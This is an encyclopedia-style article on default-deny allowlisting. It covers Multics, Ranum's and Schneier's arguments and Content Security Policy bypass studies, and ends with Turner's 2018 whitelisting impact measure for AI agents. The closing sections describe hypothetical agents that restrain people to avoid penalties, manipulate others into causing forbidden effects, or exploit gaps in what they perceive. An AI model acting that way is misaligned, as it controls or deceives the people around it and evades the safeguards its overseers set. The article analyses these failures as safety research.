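# Default deny: allowlisting in computer security and in AI safety

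## What default deny means and why it was proposed, 1965 to 1975

Default deny is a computer security rule under which a system permits only what someone has explicitly authorised. The opposite rule, default permit, allows anything that nobody has explicitly forbidden. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out the case for default deny between 1965 and 1975, while developing a computer system for many people to share. Most file permissions and many firewalls now follow the rule. Since 2018 researchers have also tried it on AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal.

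### The two rules

A request is an attempt by a person or program to do something to part of a system, such as Ann's attempt to read the payroll file. A permission covers one kind of request, so Ann may have permission to read the file but not to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial that gave default deny its classic justification. An allowlist (a whitelist in older texts) is a list of permitted requests, and a denylist (a blacklist) is a list of forbidden ones. The default is the system's decision when no entry on its list covers a request.

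Let U be the set of all requests that could reach the system, L the allowlist and D the denylist. For any request r in U:

- Default deny: permit r if r ∈ L, and otherwise refuse it.
- Default permit: refuse r if r ∈ D, and otherwise permit it.

In their survey *Access Control*, Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati call default deny the closed policy and default allow the open policy. They report that most systems use the closed policy, and that systems have usually used the open policy only where the need for protection is weak.

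Let G be the set of requests that the system's owner would want to grant after thinking about each one. If the allowlist L and the denylist D are both complete and correct, then L = G and D = U ∖ G, where U is the set of all possible requests. Granting only the requests on L then gives the same result as granting every request not on D. The choice between the two rules matters only because people make mistakes and overlook cases.

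If nobody has thought about a request, it appears on neither list. Default deny refuses it, which is an error if the request belongs to G, while default permit allows it, which is an error if it doesn't. Wrong entries have the reverse effect, because a wrong entry on an allowlist lets someone in and one on a denylist shuts someone out. Default deny therefore protects against omissions, but not against an administrator who adds the wrong name to the allowlist.

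### From Glaser's suggestion to "fail-safe defaults"

Saltzer and Schroeder credit the rule to Edward Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 while working on the early design of Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, so people who did not know or trust each other kept their files on the same machine.

There is little evidence for the date. Glaser's *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) describes a list attached to each file that sets out who may use the file and how, but it does not state a general rule about defaults. In *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), Saltzer thanks Glaser for suggesting several of the system's design principles, without saying which. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that many ideas of the period spread by word of mouth or internal memo, which makes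 their history hard to establish.

Jerome Saltzer had stated the rule by August 1973, in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, the first version of the 1974 paper. The third of its seven design principles is to base protection on permission rather than exclusion, which Saltzer contrasts with fencing off parts of an otherwise open system. The published version has only five principles, and this one comes first. In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded the list to eight and named the rule "fail-safe defaults". Engineers call a device fail-safe if it ends up in a harmless state when it breaks, so the name implies that refusing access is the harmless state. Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, treats "deny by default" as a narrower version of the idea, since fail-safe defaults can also apply to safety and control systems.

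Multics put the rule into practice with access control lists. The system divided its storage into segments, and each segment had a list of the users who could refer to it and whether each could read, write or execute it. Every running program carried an unforgeable identifier for the person responsible for it. When a program tried to use a segment, Multics compared this identifier with the entries on the list and refused access if none matched. An owner could admit a whole group, such as everyone on the "Inventory" project, with a single entry.

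Multics also allowed an exception to its own rule. An owner could admit the whole Inventory project and add a line giving one member, Smith, no access. Multics placed the more specific entry first and applied the first match. Saltzer concedes in a footnote that this violates the principle, because errors in exclusions may go undetected, but defends it as less clumsy than listing every other member of the project. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati make the same point with an administrator who wants to exclude only Bob from a group of 1,000 users. Using only permissions would take 999 entries, while one permission for the group and one refusal for Bob would have the same effect.

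The convenience carried a risk, because Multics did not warn owners who typed the name of a nonexistent user. Such a warning would have let anyone find out who was registered. An owner who misspelt "Smith" in the exclusion would have unknowingly left Smith with full access through the group entry.

### Three reasons to refuse by default

Saltzer and Schroeder first argue that a designer who starts from an open system looks for reasons to close things, and leaves open anything they find no reason to close. They call this the wrong psychological base for a secure system. They say a conservative design rests on arguments for why an object should be accessible. They offer no experiment to support this, and present all eight of their principles as lessons from experience that serve better as warnings than as absolute rules.

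A simpler argument is that even the most careful designer of a large system will give some objects too little consideration. The default determines access to those objects, and denying permission is safer.

They also argue that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that excludes people. When the first kind has a mistake, it tends to refuse access, and someone soon runs into the refusal. A mistake in the second kind tends to leave access open, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use because users don't usually try to reach things that should be off limits to them.

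A reviewer's omissions are easier to notice under default deny than under default permit. Suppose a reviewer has to decide who may open each of 1,000 files, gets 980 right and overlooks 20. Under default deny, nobody can open the 20. Users who need some of them complain within days, and the reviewer adds the missing entries. Any files that nobody needs stay closed, which does no harm. Under default permit, everyone can open all 20. If three of them hold salary records, the people who can now read those records have no reason to complain, and the people whose salaries are listed do not know that the records are open.

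Nearly fifty years later, Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, describe the same asymmetry among system administrators, whose users report refusals but rarely complain about having too much access. They also found that administrators who respond to a complaint sometimes grant more than the user needs, partly because the software's log messages do not explain what caused the refusal. In one case involving Apache, a widely used web server, the most popular answer to an online question about a refusal was to turn off access control completely. Fixing a mistaken refusal can thus create a mistaken permission that people are slower to notice. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) reports that such settings often go untested, or that people test them by hand with no fixed method. It proposes a small test environment,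 built from the live program and its data, that lists the previously refused requests a change would allow and the previously allowed requests it would refuse.

The argument from detection rests on assumptions that Saltzer and Schroeder leave unstated. One is that somebody needs the refused thing and can report the problem. A program that runs unattended overnight may be refused access and stop, with no one there to complain. Another is that the refusal does little harm before someone corrects it. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, note that wrongful refusals waste time and frustrate users, and that in settings such as health care the consequences can be very severe. A doctor who cannot open a patient's record will certainly notice, but the patient's treatment may be delayed until the error is fixed.

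Saltzer had already encountered a milder version of this problem. If a car accident disables the one manager who controls an organisation's main database, default deny keeps everyone else out. He proposed a "locksmith", an administrator who could give another manager access and whose interventions would leave a record. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves but has a panic lock that opens it in an emergency. Both keep the default but add a planned way around it for when refusal is dangerous.

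### Least privilege

The same 1975 list includes least privilege, a principle that people easily confuse with default deny. It requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. The military rule of "need to know" is one example. The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

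Under default deny, a system refuses any request that is not on the allowlist. Least privilege concerns how short the allowlist should be. In the notation above, an administrator who sets L = U puts every possible request on the list. The system still follows default deny, since it would refuse anything unlisted, but it now allows every request and so does not follow least privilege. Less extreme versions are common. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati explain that a closed system handles public information with a single permission for a group containing all users. That is sensible for a bulletin board, but the same permission on a payroll file would expose it to everyone, and default deny would not prevent it.

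Multics fell short in this way. About 300 of its roughly 2,000 program modules sat in the most protected area and could in principle compromise the whole protection system. Saltzer estimated that each had 200 lines, so an error in any of about 60,000 lines of code might compromise the system. He blamed the cost of placing functions elsewhere, the rush to get a first version running, and a failure to work out which parts of a complex subsystem needed protection. Some administrators also had too much power. The programs that prepared bills for storage needed permission to read every directory, only because Multics kept its usage figures in the directories instead of in an account file.

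Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, gave a practical way to combine the two principles in a November 2005 column for IT Architect, which also cites Marcus Ranum's essay against default permit. To follow least privilege, he advises starting with no privileges and adding only those the work requires. Bank tellers already work this way, with a small set of permitted transactions. So do receptionists, whose job descriptions list their duties without listing what they may not do, such as signing merger papers. The method depends on knowing what people do in their jobs. If an administrator does not know, the list of privileges will start too short, and the resulting complaints may lead the administrator to allow too much.

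### Complete mediation

An allowlist restricts only the requests that the system checks against it. If the list for a payroll file names only Ann, but a backup program copies the disk without checking the list and leaves the copy unprotected, anyone can read the salaries even though the list is correct. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore require complete mediation, which means the system must check every access to every object for authority. They extend this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers may be tempted to bypass the usual checks. The system also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request, because otherwise Bob could pass as Ann and read the file.

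Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati call the component that does this a reference monitor, a trusted part of the system that intercepts every request. Nobody should be able to bypass it or alter it undetected, and it should be small enough to verify rigorously. Multics partly met these requirements. Its backup and printing programs were subject to access control lists, just as ordinary users were, so an owner could prevent a file from being printed by leaving the printer program off the file's list.

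A system must also handle permissions that change while a file is open. If Ann opens the payroll file at nine and the owner removes her from the access list at ten, a system that checks only when someone opens a file will let her keep using it all day. Multics hardware instead checked each memory reference against a short record of what the program could do with that segment of memory. When an owner changed an access control list, the system updated those records at once.

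Smith judged in 2012 that complete mediation was sensible but obsolete for modern networks, where the decision about what to let in is split among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make it alone. An organisation can apply default deny at its firewall, allow email because staff need it, and still receive a virus in an allowed message.

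## Ranum's 2005 essay and the tests of practice

The engineers who built Multics applied default deny to files. In September 2005 Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, argued in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* for applying it far more widely, above all to the programs people run on their computers. The essay ranks six mistakes by how often Ranum saw them. Default permit is first, and "enumerating badness", his name for defending a system by listing known threats, is second.

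### Default permit and enumerating badness

Ranum treats enumerating badness as a special case of default permit. Default permit relies on a denylist, and the obvious way to fill one is to collect known attacks. The practice began when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, and one person could study and block them all. Antivirus companies later sold the same service by subscription. Ranum ranks the practice separately because it is so common.

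Early firewalls show how default permit fails. Network managers would connect an organisation to the internet and block incoming telnet and rlogin, which allow remote login, and FTP, which transfers files. They let everything else through. When someone found a flaw in a service that was still open, they had to decide whether to block it before an attacker got in. Many organisations did this in the early 1990s, telling themselves that hackers would never bother with them.

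Ranum tried the opposite rule on a banking website. The client wanted to use the site's load balancer, a device that shares incoming traffic among several servers, to divert known attacks to a dead end. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site instead. The load balancer sent any other request to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. Ranum reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well", though this is a consultant's assessment of a single project. The bank could also find out every valid address because it ran the site, an advantage that many organisations lack.

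The third case is a log filter that Ranum wrote for a firewall product in 1994 to alert an administrator to anything unexpected in the system's records. The first version searched for known signs of trouble. The second discarded entries that Ranum knew to be dull and showed everything else, a method Ranum named "artificial ignorance". It found errors that Ranum would never have thought to look for. A mistake in this kind of list does little damage, because an entry that nobody anticipated goes to a person, who loses a few seconds if it proves harmless. In a 2006 mailing-list message, Ranum adds that the person may then put it on the ignore list.

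Ranum would also apply the rule to email, which even a strict firewall has to let in. An organisation could quarantine every attachment, delete any programs among them, and keep a few accepted file types on a separate server for staff to collect.

### Counting good and bad programs

Ranum's best-known argument is that tracking the few good programs a person uses is easier than tracking all the bad ones. Ranum regularly used about 15 programs and had another 20 or 30 installed for occasional use, a total that the essay later rounds to "30 or so". A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. The essay claims that a computer restricted to those 30 programs would be rid of viruses, spyware, programs that give an outsider remote control, and attacks that use pre-installed software the computer's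 owner rarely needs.

The argument compares the good programs on one expert's machine with the bad programs in the world. This comparison is fair for the machine's owner, because any malicious program might reach the machine, but the owner needs only the programs he or she uses.

It is weaker support for Ranum's broader claim that there are dozens or hundreds of malicious items for every legitimate program. The antivirus company Symantec counted 54,609 new applications during part of the second half of 2007 and classed 65% of them as malicious, according to Scoop's *Malicious Attacks Focused Toward Trusted Web Sites* (2008). That is about 35,500 malicious programs to 19,100 legitimate ones, or less than two to one. Listing all the world's legitimate software would therefore also have been a large task.

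Ranum's figures for the growth of denylists soon looked low. Symantec detected 711,912 new threats in 2007, about 59,000 a month, compared with 125,243 in all of 2006. Symantec and Ranum's analysts may have counted different things, but a list that grows at that rate is hard to keep complete.

Ranum also says that default deny is "not that much harder" than default permit, but gives no measurements. In the same passage, Ranum says that few people do it because it takes dedication, thought and understanding. Ranum's own log filter needed regular attention, and in a 1997 guide to building one, Ranum calls it "a process of constant tuning".

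### Can a large organisation know its own software?

When Ranum put the idea to IT executives, they typically answered that their networks were too complicated and that nobody could know every program the business relied on. He asked in reply how people could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. He argued that they didn't need to know every detail, but that without a rough idea they could not plan for growth, disasters or security.

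The reply is fair as a criticism of management, but it does not answer the objection. A rough idea of what is running may be enough to plan for a disaster, but an allowlist must include the exact programs. If the administrator forgets the one that prints payslips, employees won't get them. Miessler, a security writer who responded when the essay was new, liked the principle but thought it impractical for ordinary administrators, because they maintain software that other people wrote and can barely get permission to install security fixes, let alone redesign the system.

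Ranum was asking for application allowlisting, in which an administrator defines the set of programs that may run on a device and the device blocks all others. The idea predates his 2005 essay. Virus Bulletin's *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) traces it to "integrity shells", which the computer scientist Fred Cohen proposed in 1990. McGraw mentions that the software company Cigital had built such a tool for a government customer years earlier, and that Microsoft had put some limits on running programs into Windows XP. Ranum had tried the Windows feature and dismissed it as one more way of listing bad programs.

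One way to keep the list current is to build it automatically. *Friendly whitelisting and other innovations* (2007), a reply in the same magazine, Virus Bulletin, points out that large organisations already test software before sending it to their staff's computers. If the allowlist is connected to the server that distributes the software, sending out a program also adds it to the list, so the administrator no longer has to compile the list by hand. However, a bad program that gets through testing is also added to the list.

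This works where one department controls what everyone runs, but it does little for people who install their own software. Carey Nachenberg of Symantec argued in Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans* that users install millions of legitimate applications a day from hundreds of thousands of suppliers, so almost no company could keep a complete list. Symantec sold antivirus software and had an interest in making this argument, but sellers of allowlisting also acknowledged the upkeep. A product director at McAfee, another security company, called it "a change-control problem" in Computerwoche's *Whitelisting made strides in 2009* and said about 300 customers were using McAfee's product. SensePost's *On vulnerability, root cause, white-listing and compliance* (2007) concedes that no company lists the websites its staff may visit, though SensePost had long advised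 companies to do so.

Government agencies have since taken up the practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to application allowlisting in 2015, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes application control in its Essential Eight, a set of basic defences for organisations. Securosis' *Endpoint Advanced Protection* (2016) says that organisations often use allowlists on servers, which usually run a small and stable set of programs. The trade accounts from 2007 to 2016 contain customer numbers and opinions but do not compare infection rates on similar computers with and without an allowlist, so they cannot show whether the protection is worth the work.

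### The 2011 exchange with Schneier

In January 2011 Ranum debated the question with Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, in a pair of magazine essays. Schneier (2011), in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, starts from the number of people a place admits. An office admits few people, so it gives them keys and locks out everyone else. A casino admits nearly everyone, so it keeps a book of the people it bans. A lock also has the advantage of working without a guard, whereas a casino needs staff to recognise the faces in its book. Software removes that advantage, because a computer can check a denylist at almost no cost.

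Schneier concludes that denylists have made sense for deciding which programs may run. Computers are so complicated, and people use them in such varied ways, that a fixed set of applications would not suit most users. The exceptions are machines with a narrow purpose, such as those in hotel lobbies and airline lounges.

George Tubin, who worked for the security company Trusteer, summarised both sides in *Blacklisting, Whitelisting and the Way Forward* (2013). In his account, Ranum puts effectiveness first, arguing that denylists had failed to keep up with the rapid growth of malicious software, that allowlists solve that problem, and that companies should accept the cost of managing them. Ranum had taken a similar line in *Security in Ten Years* (2007), a conversation with Schneier, where he argued that a computer that will run any program will always get viruses and complained that the industry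 kept repeating responses that plainly did not work. On this view, the cost of keeping an allowlist is no reason to choose a denylist, because a denylist that misses new attacks does not do the job.

Ranum also brought up passport control, which uses both kinds of list. Schneier agreed, noting that border officers wave some travellers through, arrest others, and question those in between. He thought airport security worked the same way, with a no-fly list for some passengers and "redress numbers" for people wrongly matched to it. A reader called Seth objected in a comment on the essay that this confuses default deny with default permit. An iPhone is default deny because it runs only the programs on Apple's list. Airport security is default permit because passengers on neither list can still fly, and a redress number merely overrides the no-fly list.

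Schneier was also concerned about who keeps the list. Apple decides which programs may run on an iPhone, and Nintendo did the same for its Wii games console. Schneier thought that manufacturers did this mainly to control the market and marketed it partly as security. Another reader, Rob, added that a gatekeeper's interests may differ from the user's, and that the gatekeeper can use the list against competitors. This objection applies to lists kept by outsiders. When a company builds its own list from the software it distributes, no third party decides what the company can run, though its employees still have to accept its choices.

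Despite these doubts, Schneier expected allowlists to spread to general-purpose computers. Apple's control had not hurt iPhone sales, and many people would have welcomed an allowlist on a less technical relative's computer. Schneier thought that users who wanted to stay in control would resist, and would more likely use a denylist than an allowlist of their own. The two writers agreed more than the format suggests. "Bruce and I agree on a lot of stuff," Ranum told an interviewer in a profile circulated on the mailing list Information Security News.

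Schneier's division between narrow and general-purpose machines did not always hold in practice. Mike Toecker, a reader from the American electric power industry, wrote that its control systems run a small, rarely changing set of programs, and that the industry was very interested in allowlists. But allowlists were still hard to use there, because the control programs called other small programs, loaded and unloaded code as they ran, and included some very old software. An administrator who thinks of a product as one program may have to list dozens of files to make it work.

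### Entries that admit more than intended

Allowlists can also fail when an entry admits more than its author meant. During the discussion of Ranum's essay in September 2005, a contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave noted that attackers can write effective attacks in scripting languages such as Python. To run a Python script, a computer runs an interpreter, a program that reads the script and carries out its instructions. If an administrator lists the interpreter because one department needs it, the entry may allow every Python script, including an attacker's.

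The most thorough measurement of this problem comes from the web. Many websites load scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser, from other companies' servers. In cross-site scripting, an attacker exploits a flaw in a site to insert a script into one of its pages, and the browser runs it as if the site had written it. Content Security Policy, a second line of defence against this, lets a site send the browser a list of permitted script sources, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else.

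Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, used Google's search index to test how well these policies worked. They found 26,011 distinct policies on 1,680,867 hosts and checked each automatically for known weaknesses. An attacker who had found a flaw in the page could have bypassed 94.72% of them. Among the 22,425 policies that were in force and meant to restrict scripts, the figure was 94.68%.

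Part of the trouble was that an entry usually named a whole domain when the site's author wanted only one script from it. A large domain may hold thousands of files, including scripts that include text supplied by whoever requests them and code libraries that run instructions they find in the page. These files aren't dangerous by themselves, so the domain's owner has no reason to remove them. But once a site lists the domain, an attacker can use them to run their own commands. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 had such unsafe files, although two of those domains helped an attacker only if the policy also had another risky setting. In all, 75.81% of the policies listed at least one unsafe domain.

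Coarse entries explain only part of the failure, because 90.63% of the policies had settings that removed the protection outright. These settings allowed any script written directly into the page, or scripts from any source. Many sites had scripts scattered through their pages and would have needed extensive rewriting to work with those scripts blocked.

The 2,437 policies without such settings give a cleaner test. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of them, and 41.65% listed an unsafe domain. In 14.28%, the policy restricted scripts but did not mention plug-ins such as Flash, which could also run code. Content Security Policy places no limit on a type of content that the policy omits, unless the developer has set a general default. A developer could therefore apply default deny to scripts and default permit to plug-ins without noticing.

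Longer lists were much less safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length, while very short lists were fairly secure. Complex sites may have other weaknesses too, but list length alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose each domain independently has a 20% chance of holding an unsafe file. A list of two domains then has a 36% chance of including at least one unsafe domain, and a list of 12 has a 93% chance.

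Naming a particular folder or file did not reliably solve the problem, because browsers stop checking that part of the address when a listed site redirects the request. They do this to protect users' privacy. Google ran into the problem in its own Maps Activities application. Its developers introduced an allowlist in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which was still unsafe.

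Weichselbaum and colleagues propose approving scripts one at a time. The site puts a random, single-use token in its policy and on each script it means to run, and the browser refuses any script without the token. For a script that never changes, the policy can instead contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the script's contents. Both methods keep default deny but make each allowlist entry narrower. An attacker who slips a script into the page cannot guess the token, so the browser refuses the script even if it comes from a domain the site uses every day.

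Tokens caused a new problem, because approved scripts often load others that lack the token. The researchers added an option that lets an approved script pass its approval on to the scripts it loads. Google's Maps team switched to this arrangement and had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the study. The option also makes each entry broader, because approving one script now approves every script it loads. If an attacker can change the address from which an approved script loads another, the browser will run the attacker's code, which a list of approved domains might have blocked. A site that wants both protections can send two policies, and the browser will run only scripts that satisfy both.

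## Turner's 2018 whitelisting of an AI agent's side effects

In June 2018 Alex Turner, then a student, proposed an allowlist for AI agents that learn from rewards. It lists permitted changes to the world, whereas the allowlists in Multics, on office computers and in web browsers apply to requests. Turner called the method whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase*, which he wrote under the name TurnTrout.

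*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes an agent rewarded for moving a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the agent will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the agent might also harm a lamp, a laptop or a cat. Turner argues that nobody can list every harm in advance, which was also Ranum's complaint about enumerating badness.

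Turner proposes to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". The penalty is an impact measure, which a designer adds to an agent's goal to discourage the agent from changing the world too much. One earlier idea measured impact by the total distance that particles move, which counts breaking a vase the same as saving one. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase might rescue it, collect the reward, and then smash it to return the world to its expected course.

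### How the method works

The agent must be able to divide what it sees into objects. For each object, it holds a probability distribution over classes, such as 0.5 for chair, 0.3 for phone and 0.2 for computer. A supervisor shows it examples of acceptable changes, and every change of class in those examples goes on the allowlist. When an object's probabilities shift, the agent is penalized in proportion to the probability that has moved between classes through changes not on the allowlist.

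Suppose a robot gives an object a probability of 0.8 of being a vase and 0.2 of being shards. After a collision the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so 0.7 has moved from vase to shards. If w is the weight of the penalty, the robot loses 0.7w points for the collision. Walking around the vase would lose it two points of reward. A robot that foresees both losses takes the detour when 0.7w is greater than 2, that is, when w is above about 2.9. At a weight of 2 it would break the vase, because the penalty would be only 1.4 points. Turner's version of default deny thus lets the robot make an unlisted change if the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas a security system refuses an unlisted request however much it is worth to the person asking.

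The list is directed, so permission to turn a carrot into slices does not cover the reverse. This lets the method distinguish breaking a vase from mending one. The list is also closed under transitivity, so permitting changes from A to B and from B to C also permits A to C. This can allow more than the supervisor intended. For example, a supervisor who lists unbinding a book into loose pages and turning loose pages into pulp has in effect listed pulping the book.

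Turner also describes a version without fixed classes. The agent represents each object as a point in a latent space, a learned map on which similar objects should lie close together. The allowlist holds the start and end points of each demonstrated change. For a new change from z₁ to z₂, one possible measure of how far it departs from the list is:

Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

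Here d is straight-line distance, and the minimum is over all the changes on the list. Suppose the list has one change, from (0, 0) to (3, 0). A similar change from (0, 1) to (3, 1) scores 1 + 1 = 2, while the reverse of the listed change scores 3 + 3 = 6. Awkwardly, a small change can score higher than a large one. A shift from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) scores 2.9, more than the change from (0, 1) to (3, 1), because it ends so far from the listed end point.

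The latent version is meant to spare the supervisor from demonstrating every case. One commenter doubted that it could do so safely. An agent allowed to paint a red tile blue should probably be free to paint any tile any colour, but an agent allowed to change traffic lights from red to green must not infer that it may also change them from green to red. Turner agreed that he did not see how to get reasonable generalisation of that kind. Listing one kind of tile painting would reduce the penalty for the others but not remove it.

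### The experiment

Turner tested the method by comparing two agents in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5×5 squares. One was an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns from experience how much reward each action is likely to bring, and the other added the whitelist. Both earned a reward for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible and had no explicit penalty for breaking objects. To imitate an imperfect sensor, Turner drew its confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution centred on 0.8, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.175.

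The ordinary agent always reached the goal but broke more than 80 objects over the 100 levels, while the agent with the whitelist broke almost none. At moderate noise, the agent with the whitelist also finished every level, but it failed more levels as the noise grew, up to 10.

The agent failed in the way default deny is supposed to favour, giving up some goals instead of breaking things. However, Turner varied the sensor's quality, not the list's completeness. The scores also counted only broken objects and failed levels, so they could not show whether the agent would interfere with other people.

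### Clinginess and stasis

Turner claimed that "an incomplete whitelist means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that mistakes in a list of permissions tend to cause refusals. In a security system, a program that makes no requests breaks no rules. But Turner's list covers changes in the world, and other people make changes too, so an agent that does nothing may not always comply.

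Suppose a child is about to knock over the vase while the robot watches. If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks, the robot's beliefs shift by 0.7, and at a weight of 3 it loses 2.1 points. If it locks the child out of the room, no object changes class and it loses nothing. An incomplete list can therefore cause unsafe behaviour, because each omission gives the robot something else to prevent. If a supervisor forgets to list slicing bread, the robot has a reason to stop the family from slicing it, as well as a reason not to slice it itself.

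Turner's post concedes that agents with the whitelist "are currently clingy", his term for preventing other people's changes as well as their own. In the extreme case, which he called stasis, the easiest way for the agent to avoid penalties is to put the relevant objects into some protected, unchanging state and then pursue its goal. How likely this is depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

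A later experiment produced a small case of clinginess with a simpler penalty that used no allowlist. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents in a grid of growing patterns and penalised them for departures from its starting layout. Some levels contained yellow patterns that formed at random. In those levels, the penalty made the agents more destructive, because removing new growth brought the grid closer to its original state. Like Turner's whitelisting, the penalty applied to changes the agents had not caused.

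One possible remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner had already suggested a quota, under which the agent is penalized for a kind of change only once it has happened more often than it would have without the agent. When a commenter recommended something similar, Turner replied that this would not be enough, because people react to what an agent does. If a robot cleans the kitchen and its owner then decides to cook, the robot is penalized for the eggs the owner cracks, because they would otherwise have stayed whole. The robot therefore still has a reason to keep the owner out of the kitchen.

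Two weeks later, Turner returned to the question in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. He proposed that the agent simulate the future at each step with and without its next action. The agent is penalized for an effect only if the effect appears because of that action and then actually happens. Because of the last condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalized for breaking it. The method assumes that the agent can identify everyone else in its surroundings and predict their behavior perfectly.

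Under those assumptions the agent is no longer penalised for other people's choices, so it has no reason to control them. But it can then avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating someone else into breaking the vase. Turner concluded that there may be a basic trade-off, because penalising an agent for everything that follows from its actions gives it a reason to restrict people, but exempting people's choices lets it use them to avoid the penalty. He could not find a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. In the comments he considered penalising any departure from the history that would have happened without the agent, but noted that this "locks us into a particular world-history".

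### Harms the list cannot describe

Some harms do not change what an object is. Turner's example is passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. The drive is still a drive, so the agent receives no penalty for erasing it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could drop a book where nobody can reach it, and Turner admitted he had not thought of this. The method therefore applies default deny to changes of class and default permit to everything else, much as many web policies restricted scripts but not plug-ins.

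The classes may also change as the agent learns. Suppose the list does not permit breaking a floor into tiles, but the agent later sees the floor as a collection of tiles. Removing a tile then no longer counts as changing a floor into tiles, so the penalty disappears even though nobody has edited the list. Researchers call such a change in an agent's basic concepts an ontological crisis. Turner thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such a crisis.

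Limits in the agent's perception can also let side effects go unpenalized. The agent must distinguish an object that has vanished from one that has left its field of view, or it could start a harmful process, look away, and mistake the damaged object for a new one. Turner's implementation also reduced the penalty for shifts in belief that looked like sensor noise, so a sufficiently slow change could incur very little penalty.

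### Should a careful agent need a whitelist?

A commenter whom Turner addresses as Abram considered clinginess the most damaging flaw. Abram argued that a safeguard should not change the goals of an AI that already wants what people want, but whitelisting gives the agent a new interest in keeping everything still. Abram also saw a dilemma in how far ahead the penalty should look. If it covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to care if the vases fall after it finishes. If it also covers later effects, the agent might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would cause many changes that aren't on the whitelist.

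Turner accepted that clinginess was the central difficulty, and thought his method would probably put cured patients into stasis. He rejected another of Abram's suggestions, that an agent already sure of its plans would register no change in its beliefs and so incur no penalty. The method compares the agent's beliefs about an object's state from one moment to the next, so the agent is penalized for breaking the vase even if it foresaw the break.

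Someone else asked whether avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. Orders such as "make money" or "win this war" require many side effects, and an agent can choose among them only if it has a detailed model of its user's values. With such a model, it could also do simple tasks safely without a separate penalty. Turner answered that an impact measure is a backup, like an off-switch, for cases where nobody can be sure that the agent's values are right. That is a reason to have a backup, but it leaves open how an agent with a short allowlist could run a business. Turner expected whitelisting to help with short- and medium-term systems and doubted that it would still work in much more capable ones.

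### Asking before changing things

Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply default deny more strictly in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). They describe the world by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that some features are free to change and that others are locked. It treats any feature it has not been told about as locked, and looks for the best plan in which no locked feature ever changes.

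In their example, a robot must switch off a device across the room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot may ask the user one question about at most k features. It first discards features that no sensible plan would change, such as a box in a far corner. Then it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(q) = max [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ]

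Here u(q, C) is the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks question q, if C is the set of features the user is in fact happy to see changed. The maximum is over every rival question q′ and every possible C. Suppose permission to cross the carpet would save five minutes, permission to move a box would save two, and the robot can ask about only one. The robot asks about the carpet, because that can turn out at most two minutes worse than asking about the box, whereas asking about the box can turn out five minutes worse.

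Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6×6 grids with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few. Their 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes*, considers an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

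When a commenter compared his method with that of Zhang and colleagues, Turner listed several advantages of his. He said it can work out effects from object classes, whereas theirs needs someone to list every feature. It can also work in unpredictable environments and accept an unlisted change when the reward is high enough. But Zhang and colleagues' agent does not break the vase just because the detour is long. They also consider the demands on the user's attention, because asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious".

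The stricter rule is also prone to clinginess. It bans states in which a locked feature has changed, whoever changed it, so an agent in a shared house might have to stop a visitor from walking on the carpet. The problem did not arise in the tests, where the world was fully predictable and the carpets changed only when the robot walked on them.

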